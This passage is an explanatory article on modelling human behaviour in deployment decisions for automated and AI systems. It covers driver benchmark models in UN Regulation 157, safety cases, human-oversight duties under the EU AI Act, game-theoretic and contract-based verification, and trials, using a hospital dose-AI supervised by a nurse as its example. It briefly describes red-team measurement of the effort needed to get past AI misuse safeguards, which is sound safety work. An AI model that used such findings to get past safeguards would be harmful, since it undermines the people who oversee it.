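No published study appears to have tested Pandya and colleagues' filter with human participants. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) did include people in a test of a different method, which needs no model of human behaviour.

In their method, the person and the AI exchange lists of possible answers as they talk. The AI's list should keep the right dose if the nurse's list contains it, and add it if hers doesn't. The hospital chooses how often the AI may fail at each, perhaps in 5% of cases. After each case, the method compares the lists with the right answer and adjusts how strict it is, which holds the long-run failure rates near the chosen limits however the nurse behaves. The failure rates kept to the limits in tests with simulated users on medical diagnoses and with crowdworkers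 on picture puzzles. Changing the limits shifted the crowdworkers' accuracy in predictable ways.

The guarantee covers the AI's list, not the dose the nurse finally gives. A list of every possible dose would satisfy both limits, so the method also tries to keep the lists short. The method controls an average over many cases, so it does not rule out a single fatal error. It also needs the right answer after every case, but a hospital often never finds out what the best dose would have been.

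## How do regulators use models of people to decide on deployment?

A regulator has to approve or refuse a machine even without a good model of the people around it. Most regulators rely on expert judgement to assess human behaviour. The main exception is automated driving, where one international regulation includes equations that model a human driver and that an engineer can run on a computer.

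### A driver written into a regulation

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake a car on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. While the system is on, it must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A collision counts as preventable if a "competent and careful" human driver could have avoided it.

The regulation uses this imaginary driver as a standard for the machine. It also covers the real person in the driver's seat, who may have to take over, but it doesn't rely on that person responding. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must perform a manoeuvre that minimizes risk, such as coming to a stop. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX, by contrast, depended on the pilots responding promptly.

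In the hospital, the yardstick would compare the AI with a careful nurse who sets doses alone. It would not show whether a nurse supervising the AI catches its errors.

The regulation has a fixed rule for cut-ins, in which a slower car moves into the automated car's lane. The time to collision is the gap between the cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. The automated car must avoid a crash if, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking,

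time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The first term is the shortest time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² can still prevent a crash, and the 0.35 seconds allows for a delay. The rule applies only if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

For guidance on which other crashes are preventable, the regulation offers two driver models. It calls them performance models 1 and 2, but "threshold model" and "fuzzy model" describe them better:

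| | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a reaction | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | The two cars' projected paths conflict and the gap is too short |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to perceive the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | 7.6 m/s², once the time to collision is below 2 s | Up to 4 m/s² as a precaution, up to 6 m/s² in an emergency |
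| Build-up of braking | 12.65 m/s² per second | 12.65 m/s² per second |

The fuzzy model gets its name from fuzzy logic, which replaces a yes-or-no judgement with a score between 0 and 1. As the gap shortens, the score rises and the simulated driver brakes harder.

### One cut-in, two verdicts

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A car in the next lane is 22 metres ahead and travelling at 20 metres per second. Both cars are 1.8 metres wide, 4.5 metres long and centred in lanes 3.5 metres wide. The slower car now drifts sideways towards the automated car's lane at 1 metre per second.

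The other car's wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking after about 1.15 seconds. By then the gap is 10.5 metres and the time to collision is 1.05 seconds. The fixed rule requires the automated car to avoid a crash only if the time to collision is above 10/12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, so the rule does not apply here.

In the threshold model, the other car takes 0.375 seconds to drift far enough to trigger a reaction, and the simulated driver needs another 1.15 seconds to start braking. By then the gap has shrunk to 6.75 metres, but the driver needs about 9.5 metres to slow to the other car's speed. The cars collide with a speed difference of about 23 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable.

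The fuzzy model compares two times. The other car will close the sideways gap of 1.7 metres in 1.7 seconds. The automated car would need (22 + 4.5 + 4.5)/10 = 3.1 seconds to get completely past it, and the model adds 0.1 seconds to that. Since 1.7 is less than 3.2, the paths conflict as soon as the drift begins. The simulated driver starts braking after 0.75 seconds, with 14.5 metres left, and needs less than 11 metres at full braking, so the crash counts as preventable.

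An automated car that crashed here would fail if judged by one model and pass if judged by the other, and the regulation lets an authority use either model as guidance.

### Testing the benchmark on real near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They used 38 cut-ins from a US study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in everyday driving. In each, the volunteer had braked and narrowly avoided a crash. They reconstructed each event in a simulator, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model drive instead. With no braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

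| Compared with the real driver, the model | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Never braked, without a crash | 4 | 0 |

The threshold model typically braked half a second later than the real drivers (the median), and the fuzzy model 0.7 seconds earlier.

In the threshold model's three crashes, the other car moved sideways relatively fast. The model's delay is the same however urgent the situation is. In the worked example, a car drifting at half a metre per second is about 10 centimetres over the marking when the simulated driver brakes, while a car drifting at 2 metres per second is 1.8 metres over, which is the car's whole width.

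The fuzzy model, by contrast, sometimes brakes too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the real driver, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues argue that a competent driver wouldn't brake every time a car in the next lane drifts slightly.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because an event counts as a near-crash only if the real driver avoided the crash. This probably explains little of the result, though, since only three of the 685 events the researchers sampled from were crashes. The volunteers were ordinary drivers rather than especially careful ones, although the researchers left out events to which distraction contributed. A model that crashes where three of them didn't therefore poorly represents a competent and careful driver. The study can't show how often the model would fail in general, because it covers only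 38 events, all of them cut-ins in which the driver braked rather than steered.

The choice of data affects which model looks better. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), from the European Commission's research centre, tested four models on real traffic and found the fuzzy model the most suitable. On that basis, the Commission's researchers, who had also designed the fuzzy model, proposed adding it to the regulation. Their data came from everyday driving, in which emergencies are rare. Olleja and colleagues want models tested on near-crashes and crashes as well.

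A benchmark can do damage by being too lax or too strict. If an authority relied on the threshold model, a car that crashed in those three events could pass because the model crashed too. Relying on the fuzzy model could lead the authority to reject a car that is safer than a person but less cautious than the model. In his doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, Olleja (2026) adds that nobody has made clear what "guidance" means. Manufacturers might therefore treat beating the models as proof that their systems are good enough. He suggests building urgency into the models, for example through the other car's sideways speed.

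### Rules for the road instead of a model driver

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, takes another approach. It defines how a car must behave so that no crash would occur if everyone obeyed the same rules. For a car following another, a slightly simplified version of its safe distance is

*v*ᵣ × *ρ* + *v*ᵣ² / (2 × *b*ᵣ) − *v*𝒻² / (2 × *b*𝒻),

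where *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *b*ᵣ is the braking that the rear car can be relied on to achieve, and *b*𝒻 is the hardest braking expected of the front car. (The full version allows for the rear car speeding up during the response time.) With the cut-in speeds, a response time of 0.75 seconds and braking of 4 and 7 m/s², the safe distance is 22.5 + 112.5 − 28.6, or about 106 metres. The fuzzy model uses almost the same expression for the distance beyond which its driver does nothing.

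RSS can give a guarantee in the sense used earlier, and *b*𝒻 is one of its operational assumptions. If the front car hits a stationary lorry, it decelerates at more than 7 m/s² and the guarantee no longer holds.

Under RSS, a driver who cuts in 22 metres ahead when the safe distance is 106 metres has broken the rules and is therefore responsible for a resulting crash. This may help a court, but a regulator also wants to know whether the automated car could have avoided the crash. The Commission's study criticizes RSS for assuming that a driver either brakes fully or does nothing, as the regulation's original models did. Defensive drivers brake gently beforehand, and the study found that this anticipation greatly reduces the number of unpreventable crashes.

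### From pass marks to safety cases

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted two matching regulations for automated driving systems of all kinds, one for each international agreement under which countries accept vehicle rules. According to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), they rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance figure for vehicles to reach.

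Manufacturers must have auditors check how they manage safety over a driverless vehicle system's whole life, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. They must show that their simulators and other test environments are credible, and test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. After launch, they must keep monitoring and reporting its performance.

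Regulation 185, the version of the rules that applies to countries with a formal approval system, can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives those countries six months to object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was too optimistic for this version.

An automated system must still do at least as well as a competent and careful driver, but manufacturers now have more freedom in how they apply this standard. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) mentions two approaches, one based on a reference driver and the other on behaviour. Another draft recorded by GlobalAutoRegs would require manufacturers to explain their choice, without presuming that any approach is better than the others. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027,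 according to GlobalAutoRegs.

This flexibility avoids writing a faulty driver model into law, but it also lets manufacturers choose the benchmark for their own systems. A company could choose the threshold model because it is easy to outperform. An authority can prevent this by asking how the chosen benchmark performed on real near-crashes, as Olleja and colleagues did.

### Where the human model enters a safety case

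A safety case starts with a main claim, for example, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its author divides this into smaller claims, argues that together they establish the main one, and supports each with evidence. The case should also include the assumptions the argument depends on and the conditions of use.

In the dose case, the hospital might claim that no more than three harmful doses a day reach patients:

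| Supporting claim | Evidence | What it assumes about people |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital has looked for the main hazards | An STPA analysis and incident records | The analysts know how staff really work |
| The AI proposes at most 20 harmful doses a day | Pharmacists' review of a sample of proposals | The pharmacists recognize harmful doses |
| The nurse misses at most 15% of them | Planted errors during normal shifts | She checks as well on other days as during the test |
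| The pump delivers only what she approved | A model-checking proof and tests | Nobody bypasses the approval screen |

The main claim rests on the calculation 20 × 0.15 = 3. If the nurse misses 10 of 100 planted errors, her measured miss rate is 10%, but her true rate could plausibly be as high as 18%, which would let through 3.6 doses a day. That evidence is too weak to support the claim. If she misses 30 of 300, the upper limit is about 14%, or 2.8 doses a day, and the claim holds if the assumptions are correct.

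A statement such as "a trained nurse approves every dose" names a safeguard without showing how well it works. An assessor can find such gaps by asking what would happen to the main claim if the person did nothing. In the hospital, all 20 harmful doses would get through. Human inaction matters much less for a car that stops by itself when nobody takes over.

Some systems unavoidably depend on a person, such as the driver assistance systems covered by UN Regulation 171 (EUR-Lex text). Under the regulation, drivers remain responsible for the car and must permanently monitor the road and the system. Decades of human factors research suggest that people perform this legal duty badly. A camera can check where drivers are looking, but Olleja points out that drivers can look at a threat without perceiving it. A safety case based on gaze would therefore need further evidence, such as how quickly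 drivers respond when the system makes a mistake.

Monitoring after approval can test these assumptions, but only if the operator collects the right data. The hospital could not estimate its nurse's miss rate well from complaints and known injuries, because many harmful doses go unnoticed. It would have to keep planting errors to see how many the nurse misses, and decide in advance what miss rate would make it withdraw the AI.

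### Duties to keep a person in charge

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many medical devices. Providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A separate article requires organizations that use the AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

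The Act contains no model of the overseer and sets no minimum performance. The hospital's screen could include a warning about over-reliance, a button to reject the dose and another to stop the pump. These would arguably cover most of the list, even if the nurse missed 17 of the 20 harmful doses. The word "effectively" in the law could support a stricter reading, but providers have no figure to aim for.

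Providers are meant to show compliance through technical documentation and a formal assessment, which for many medical devices involves an independent body. Those that follow a harmonized European standard are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Act's requirements were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the standards were not ready. A standard could make Article 14 much more useful by requiring tests with planted errors, though it would probably have to leave the acceptable miss rate to each field.

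The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes in more detail how people and AI work together. Its 2024 guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person (level 1) from AI that works in a team with one (level 2). Level 2 covers both cooperation, where the AI helps the person reach her own goal and their tasks are divided beforehand, and collaboration, where they share a goal and can redivide the work as the situation changes. The more the AI shares in the work, the more the developer has to show about communication and shared awareness of the situation. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards formal rules.

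EASA's guidance does not model pilots with equations either, but aviation has an established way to produce evidence. European rules for large aircraft already require a cockpit that trained crews can use safely and that helps them manage the errors they are expected to make. Manufacturers show this partly by having pilots fly realistic scenarios in simulators. A hospital could use the same method with nurses and simulated patients, but it would need to include realistic faults, which were missing from Boeing's tests.

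### Claims about the users of general-purpose AI

Developers of general-purpose AI have started to write safety cases, but mostly about what an AI model can do or how well its safeguards resist attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is unusual in making an explicit claim about users. Its hypothetical developer hires testers to measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then uses a model of would-be attackers to estimate how many that effort would deter. The people in this model want to cause harm, so it doesn't cover, for example, a patient who trusts a wrong answer.

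Anthropic's decision to make automatic checks the default in its programming agent is closer to the nurse's situation. The company planted dangerous commands and found that only 13.6% of testers refused them. This measurement of users' behaviour supported a deployment decision, but no authority had to approve the change. In a safety case, the company would also have to state an acceptable rate for missed commands and show that the new arrangement meets it with real users.

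### What each regime gives a decision-maker

Someone deciding on deployment needs a limit on acceptable harm, a tested description of the people involved, evidence from the person and machine together, and a rule for when to withdraw the system. The regimes supply different parts of this:

| Regime | Person it describes | Required performance | Main evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
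| UN Regulation 157 | A careful driver in the machine's place | Avoid the crashes that this driver could prevent | Simulation, tests and documents | A driver model that matches careful drivers |
| The 2026 UN regulations | A careful driver, as the manufacturer defines one | At least as safe as that driver | Safety case, audit and monitoring | An agreed way to test the manufacturer's definition |
| AI Act, Article 14 | An overseer who can understand, override and stop the AI | No figure | Documentation and assessment | A measure of whether oversight works |
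| EASA's guidance | A trained user with defined tasks | No figure for the user | Analysis and trials with users | Final rules, and evidence on rare errors |

The hospital can't take its limit on harmful doses from any of these regimes, but it could borrow the idea behind Regulation 157 and compare the new arrangement with the present one. Suppose four harmful doses a day reach patients now, but only one would if every nurse were as careful as the best. Three a day with the AI would improve on current practice but still fail the "competent and careful" standard. The hospital has to choose between these two comparisons before it runs the test, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick the one the AI passes.

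## Can the frameworks be joined into one, and should they be?

A hospital that applied every framework so far would have an error probability for its nurse, a proof about its approval screen, a list of unsafe scenarios and a filter for drug levels. It couldn't simply add these up, because the frameworks describe the person differently and reach different kinds of conclusion:

| Framework | Model of the person | Time | Uncertainty | Failure | Conclusion |
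|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theories of automation and trust | Tendencies, such as checking a reliable machine less | Before and after a breakdown | Averages over experiments | Poor detection or recovery | Direction of an effect |
| Human reliability analysis | An error probability for each step | Order of steps, sometimes a time limit | Probabilities | Failing a defined task | Risk estimate |
| Manual control theory | An equation with a delay | Continuous | A small random part, often left out | Growing oscillation | Stability margin |
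| Computational rationality | Someone who does the best they can within limits | Step by step | Probabilities | Whatever the analyst specifies | Predicted strategy |
| Model checking | Beliefs, procedures and slips | Order of events | Every possibility, usually without probabilities | Breaking a stated property | Proof or counterexample |
| STPA | A controller with beliefs about the process | Too early, too late, too long | None | Losses that the analysts name | List of scenarios |
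| Assistance game | Someone who knows the goal | Step by step | Probabilities | Low reward | Best policy |
| Safety game | A set of allowed actions | Step by step, without end | Worst case | Entering the failure set | Guarantee under assumptions |

The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* offers a check on this table, because it classifies models by whether they handle time, probability and belief. Of its 12 entries for formal models, five handle time, one handles probability and three allow reasoning about what a person believes. None of those three handles time or probability as well. Most of the simulation models handle time and some handle probability, but none handles belief.

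The survey doesn't count checks for mode confusion as reasoning about belief, although they include a variable for what the operator thinks. The difference matters when beliefs are about other beliefs. For example, a nurse may approve a dose because she thinks the AI has taken an allergy into account, while its designers assumed that she would check. Logics of knowledge and belief can express this. According to the survey, researchers used one to reproduce the investigators' finding that the pilots of Air France flight 447 believed none of their displays just before the crash. But standard versions assume that people know everything that follows from what they know. A nurse who knew the patient's weight and the dosing rule would then always know the right dose, so the model would leave out the dosing errors that worry the hospital.

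### One model that contains the others

The main candidate for a common formalism is the partially observable stochastic game. It generalizes the games described earlier by allowing any number of players, with different payoffs, and a state that may change partly by chance. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) catalogues the simpler models that result from restricting it. With one player, it becomes the standard model of decision-making with incomplete information. If every player receives the same payoff, it becomes the type of model the assistance game is based on.

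Garrido-Merchán also sets a standard for such claims. One model contains another only if the translation preserves the value of every strategy, and therefore which strategies are best. A resemblance in form isn't enough. Four of the frameworks come close to meeting this standard:

- For model checking, the analyst removes chance and lets an opponent make every choice that the model leaves open, such as the nurse's next key press. The opponent wins by reaching a forbidden state. The screen is safe exactly when the opponent can't win.
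- For human reliability analysis, the analyst removes choice and keeps chance. A harmful proposal leads to "caught" with probability 0.9 and to "missed" with probability 0.1. If a second nurse checks, the state also records whether the first one missed the error, so the second can have a higher miss rate in that case.
- For a control loop, the person follows a fixed rule, which is to correct in proportion to the error a moment ago. The state has to include recent errors because she is responding to an old one.
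- For a safety game, the person becomes an opponent who can see everything, and the AI loses once the system enters the failure set. To keep the size of the safety margin as well, the state has to record the lowest margin so far.

The claim is therefore largely true, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a translation can preserve the answer and still make it harder to compute. For the pilot with a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the formula from manual control theory gives a phase margin of 21° in one line. In a game with steps of 0.1 seconds, the state must include the present error and the three before it. If each can take 100 values, the game has 100 million states.

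Trust and situation awareness fit only in part. An analyst can add a number for the nurse's trust to the state, and a rule for how it changes, but has little basis for choosing the rule. Suppose each good proposal reduces by a fixed fraction the chance that she checks the next one. After 49 good proposals, she is still 95% likely to check if the fraction is 0.1%, but only 61% likely if it is 1%. The game is well defined with either fraction. The survey describes trust, workload and situation awareness as understood qualitatively but difficult to define precisely or measure directly. Critics have dismissed them as "folk models", while Parasuraman and colleagues have defended them with experimental evidence. Situation awareness would also need a rule linking it to action, because operators sometimes make poor decisions while fully aware of the situation.

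STPA doesn't fit at all, because its purpose is to find the states and actions an analyst must list before writing down a game.

### What the general model costs

Researchers can use the general model to answer questions that they can't answer with the separate frameworks. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two rescuers must each choose one of two doors, and a victim is behind one of them. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both choose the right door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. If they score −2 for choosing different doors, they should follow their signals, which averages 5.36. If they score −20 for choosing different doors, following the signals averages −0.4, even though the signals are just as accurate, and they do better to ignore them and always choose the same door, which averages 0. By the same logic, a hospital can't judge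 the value of a more accurate warning without knowing what happens when the nurse and the AI take conflicting actions.

Such answers quickly become too hard to compute. A player with two actions and two possible observations has about two million possible policies for three decisions in a row, and more than 10¹⁰² for five. A lone player can summarize everything it has seen so far as a set of probabilities for the current state. With two players, that summary is not enough, because the AI also has to predict the nurse, whose next action depends on things that only she has seen, and she has to predict the AI.

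Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that this difficulty is unavoidable when two or more players share a goal but have separate, incomplete views. No algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the problem's size (roughly, a fixed power of it). The proof doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. If the game has no time limit, no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. The assistance game avoids the worst of this because the person's only private information is her preferences, but a real nurse also has private information from seeing the patient.

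In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identified restricted versions of the problem that are easier, some of them solvable in polynomial time. One such restriction is that one agent's actions don't affect the other's part of the world, which isn't true of a nurse and an AI treating the same patient. In all the classes they studied, letting the agents communicate didn't change the worst-case difficulty. The problem does become easier if the agents share every observation, but a nurse can't type in everything she notices at the bedside.

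A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be manageable in practice. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver for games in which one player has incomplete information and must stay safe whatever the surroundings do. In the paper's example, a robot approaches a wall with one door at heights between 0 and 1 and another between 2 and 3. It gets a single reading of its height, which is either 1 too high or 1 too low, and it never finds out which. It can still get through if it remembers the reading, adds its later movements and steers until the total is between 1 and 2, because its true height then matches one door or the other.

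The solver first works out what the player needs to remember, then how the player should act. It solved 29 of 30 test problems involving drones, robots, landers and computer networks, in a median time of 15.6 seconds. This is real progress on hidden information, and a drug-level filter working from an old blood test faces a similar problem. However, the opponents in these test problems follow short formulas, and none is a person with her own beliefs.

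### Joining separate models with contracts

The alternative is to keep several models and agree on how to connect them. *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (2023) describes the usual device, an assume–guarantee contract. For each part of a system, it states what the part assumes about its surroundings and what the part promises if those assumptions hold. The parts fit together when each one's assumptions follow from the promises of the others. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (2020) adds that engineers can use a different method for each part, such as ordinary testing for a component whose inner workings they can't inspect. The hospital's contracts might look like this:

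| Part | Assumes | Promises | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | The patient's record is up to date | At most 20 of the day's 1,000 proposals are harmful | Pharmacists review a sample |
| Screen | The AI may revise a dose at any time | Every revised dose needs a new approval | Model checking |
| Nurse | At most 100 proposals arrive in an hour | She misses at most 15% of harmful proposals | Planted errors |
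| Pump | Approvals come only from the screen | It delivers exactly the approved dose | Proof and bench tests |

If all the assumptions hold, at most 20 × 0.15 = 3 harmful doses a day reach patients on average. An analyst can also work backwards to find a missing contract. If the hospital accepts an average of no more than three harmful doses a day and the AI proposes up to 20, the nurse's contract must be to miss no more than 15% of them. *Pacti* (2023) notes that earlier tools gave limited support for calculating missing contracts.

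Writing the contracts down shows that the nurse's promise depends on the pace of proposals, which no other contract limits. Over a 12-hour day, 1,000 proposals average 83 an hour, yet the AI might send 300 at once when the morning's lab results arrive. The AI would still have kept its promise, but the nurse's would no longer apply. The hospital could add a queue that releases at most 100 proposals an hour, though some patients would then wait longer for their drugs.

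Changing the assumptions about the nurse can break the chain. Experiments suggest that people check less when errors are rare, so the analyst might add an assumption that at least 15 proposals a day are harmful, as in the test that produced her miss rate. Suppose a better AI makes only five harmful proposals a day. That is well within its limit of 20, but the assumption about the nurse is now false, so the hospital can't rule out that she misses all five, which is more than the three it accepts.

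The patients may well be safer than before, because she would probably catch some of the five, but the hospital can no longer argue that the limit holds. If the AI improved further, to three harmful proposals a day, the limit would hold even if she never checked. Until then, the hospital could plant 15 harmful proposals a day. If they are as hard to spot as the real ones, her miss rate should stay within 15%, and at most 0.75 real harmful doses a day would get through on average.

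Most contracts are statements that either hold or don't, while a promise about a nurse is a rate with a margin of error. *Science of Safe AI* describes statistical guarantees as difficult to combine when a system mixes AI with traditional software. Suppose that tests leave a 5% chance that each of the four promises in the table is false. Unless the hospital knows how these chances are related, it can be only 80% sure that all four are true. Models of people are also hard to combine. The 2023 survey notes that researchers usually can't calculate the workload of two simultaneous tasks from separate ratings and have to collect new ones. A nurse who keeps one contract for checking doses and another for answering alarms may therefore keep neither when she has to do both at once.

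### A pilot and a software co-pilot

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) uses contracts to analyse a pilot and a software co-pilot in an air taxi. In one scenario, tall buildings disrupt satellite positioning, and the co-pilot recommends another sensor. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot always makes the final decision.

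They wrote contracts for the pilot and the co-pilot and proved nine properties of the team. One is that if the pilot disagrees that a sensor is unreliable, the aircraft keeps using the sensor. They then translated the co-pilot's program for a model checker to check whether the program satisfied its contract.

The work uncovered nine errors: five in the co-pilot's design, two in the translation, one in the co-pilot's requirements and one in the pilot's. The pilot's contract had him choosing a new landing site one time step too late. The most serious design error was probably that the co-pilot could recommend switching to a sensor without checking that the sensor was reliable. The team found it by comparing the program with its contract, which is good evidence that contracts are useful during design.

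The evidence that they prove a human–machine team safe is weaker. The pilot's contract already assumed the first of the nine properties, that the pilot responds to alerts. The tools for the team and the co-pilot also used different logics, so for several requirements the researchers checked only the closest equivalent. A chain of contracts breaks if one tool proves something slightly different from what the next one assumes.

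Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because nobody can impose requirements on a person the way an engineer can on a component. They suggest testing these requirements with pilots in a simulator, or having the display enforce some of them, such as by greying out commands that don't apply. They left late or missing pilot responses to future work. Jennifer Davis's *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* describes how the project later analysed delayed responses. The project also added a co-pilot that learns how early the pilot wants a warning, and proved each of its requirements again.

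### Objections to a formal union

Critics of formal unification can point out that people adapt to the safeguards an analysis recommends. Suppose the nurse misses three of 20 harmful doses (15%), and the hospital adds a pump limit that blocks five of the 20 whatever she does. If she keeps checking as before, 2.25 get through on average. But if she relies on the limit and her miss rate rises above 20%, more than three get through, which is worse than before the limit was added. Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal verification for human-centred trust in AI*, argues more generally that static verification can't capture trust that changes over time. An analyst can add the change to the model, as in the earlier example of falling trust, but then needs to measure how fast it happens. The hospital would have to repeat its tests with planted errors after installing the limit.

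Precise results may also create false confidence. In the air taxi project, one wrongly declared variable allowed the model checker to prove properties that should have failed. The researchers noticed the error, but a hospital manager who saw only the word "proved" would not have. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees from 104 papers on machines that sense and act in the physical world. Assumptions about the mathematical model were the most common type. Explicit assumptions about human behaviour were rare, partly because the survey excluded research on human interaction. They also found that papers tended to state conditions on sensors and perception too vaguely, even where safety depended on them.

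But informal analysis has hidden assumptions too. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond at once to an unwanted MCAS input didn't come from an overly elaborate formal model. A contract would at least have put that assumption on a list of things to test. Li and colleagues want researchers to report and test their assumptions, which seems a better response to false confidence than giving up on proofs.

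Another objection is about who defines harm. Salehi Fathabadi warns that technical correctness without public understanding risks becoming "certification theatre", and proposes "participatory verification", in which the formal specification includes the values of the people affected. A hospital that sets its drug limit without asking patients might prevent every overdose but leave many patients in avoidable pain, and patients differ in how much drowsiness they would accept for less pain. Under the proposal, analysts would also verify how trust develops and who is responsible when something goes wrong. The method has not been tested so far, and the position paper only illustrates it with a case about coordinating self-driving vehicles.

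Formal methods could help here, because a patient can challenge a written limit more easily than a clinician's unstated judgement. That works only if patients can understand the limit, and according to the 2023 survey, even human factors specialists may not always be able to interpret the output of verification tools. Contracts could also make responsibility clearer. If 300 proposals arrive at once and the nurse misses some harmful ones, neither she nor the AI has violated a contract. The fault lies with whoever connected the two without limiting the rate of proposals. But a hospital might treat the nurse's measured miss rate as something she agreed to and blame her for exceeding it.

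### Trials and monitoring instead

The most practical objection is that a hospital could measure outcomes instead of modelling people. In a randomized trial, it would assign some wards to use the AI and others to continue current practice, then compare how many harmful doses reach patients. The result would reflect the nurses' adaptation, their fatigue and any interactions the analysts had not foreseen.

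This works well for common harms. Suppose that four in 1,000 doses are harmful now and three in 1,000 would be with the AI. If doses were independent, a trial with about 55,000 doses in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 1,000 doses a day per group, that would take about eight weeks. Pharmacists would have to check the doses, and the hospital would need more data if nurses or wards differed greatly.

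Trials are much less useful for rare harms. To detect a rise in fatal doses from one to two in 10,000, the trial would need about 235,000 doses per group, which would take nearly eight months. Detecting a rise from one to two in a million would take 64 years. The 2023 survey cites a similar estimate for self-driving cars, which would have to drive billions of miles to establish their safety statistically.

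Developers may also replace the AI before the trial ends. *Science of Safe AI* notes that existing clinical trial methods suit structured data better than AI systems trained on constantly changing data. It calls for statistical tools that allow retraining without lowering evaluation standards. Monitoring continues after an update but detects harm only after somebody has suffered it.

Contracts can make trials more efficient. When the AI changes, the hospital has to repeat its tests of the proposals and the nurse's miss rate, but it doesn't have to verify the pump again if the pump's assumptions still hold. Trials can also show that a contract is wrong. If the contracts imply at most three harmful doses a day and six occur in a trial, at least one promise or assumption is false, and the hospital knows which ones to check.

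### Tests for a common formalism

Participants in the 2025 workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* wanted AI systems that cause no harm however users behave, even if they make mistakes, try to game the system or use it in unintended ways. This is impossible for some systems. As the drug-level example showed, an AI that can only advise can't protect a patient if the nurse may skip any dose. The workshop's open questions are more realistic, and include how to measure safety when people and machines adapt to each other and how a system can fail gracefully.

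The workshop report also says that safety may consist of several goals that nobody can rank against each other, such as avoiding overdoses and respecting a patient's wishes, but a game with a single payoff forces a ranking. The participants called for methods that can leave some outcomes unranked and change priorities with the situation. They also wanted a language that can express safety requirements of different kinds, including absolute rules, statistical limits and whether people feel safe.

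Anyone who proposes a common formalism should be able to show that it passes these tests:

1. It reproduces the correct results of existing frameworks, such as a pilot's phase margin or the thousandfold overdose caused by confused units.
2. It predicts something about a human–AI pair that no existing framework does, and an experiment confirms it. One example would be how much a nurse's miss rate rises after the AI improves.
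3. It can combine a rule that must never be broken with a measured rate, and carry the margin of error through to the answer.
4. It expresses every assumption about people as something that a hospital can measure, and states what still holds if the assumption is false.
5. It produces an answer for a realistic case before the AI's next update.
6. Two teams that analyse the same hospital separately reach similar conclusions.
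7. Patients and nurses can understand its definition of harm and get it changed.

The partially observable stochastic game does well on the first test and badly on the fifth. Contracts do better on the fourth and fifth but are still weak on the third. The second test is the most important for deciding whether unification is worth the effort, and it can be run before there is a complete theory. A hospital about to install a better AI could ask supporters of each approach to record predictions of the nurse's new miss rate, then plant errors and see whose prediction was closest.
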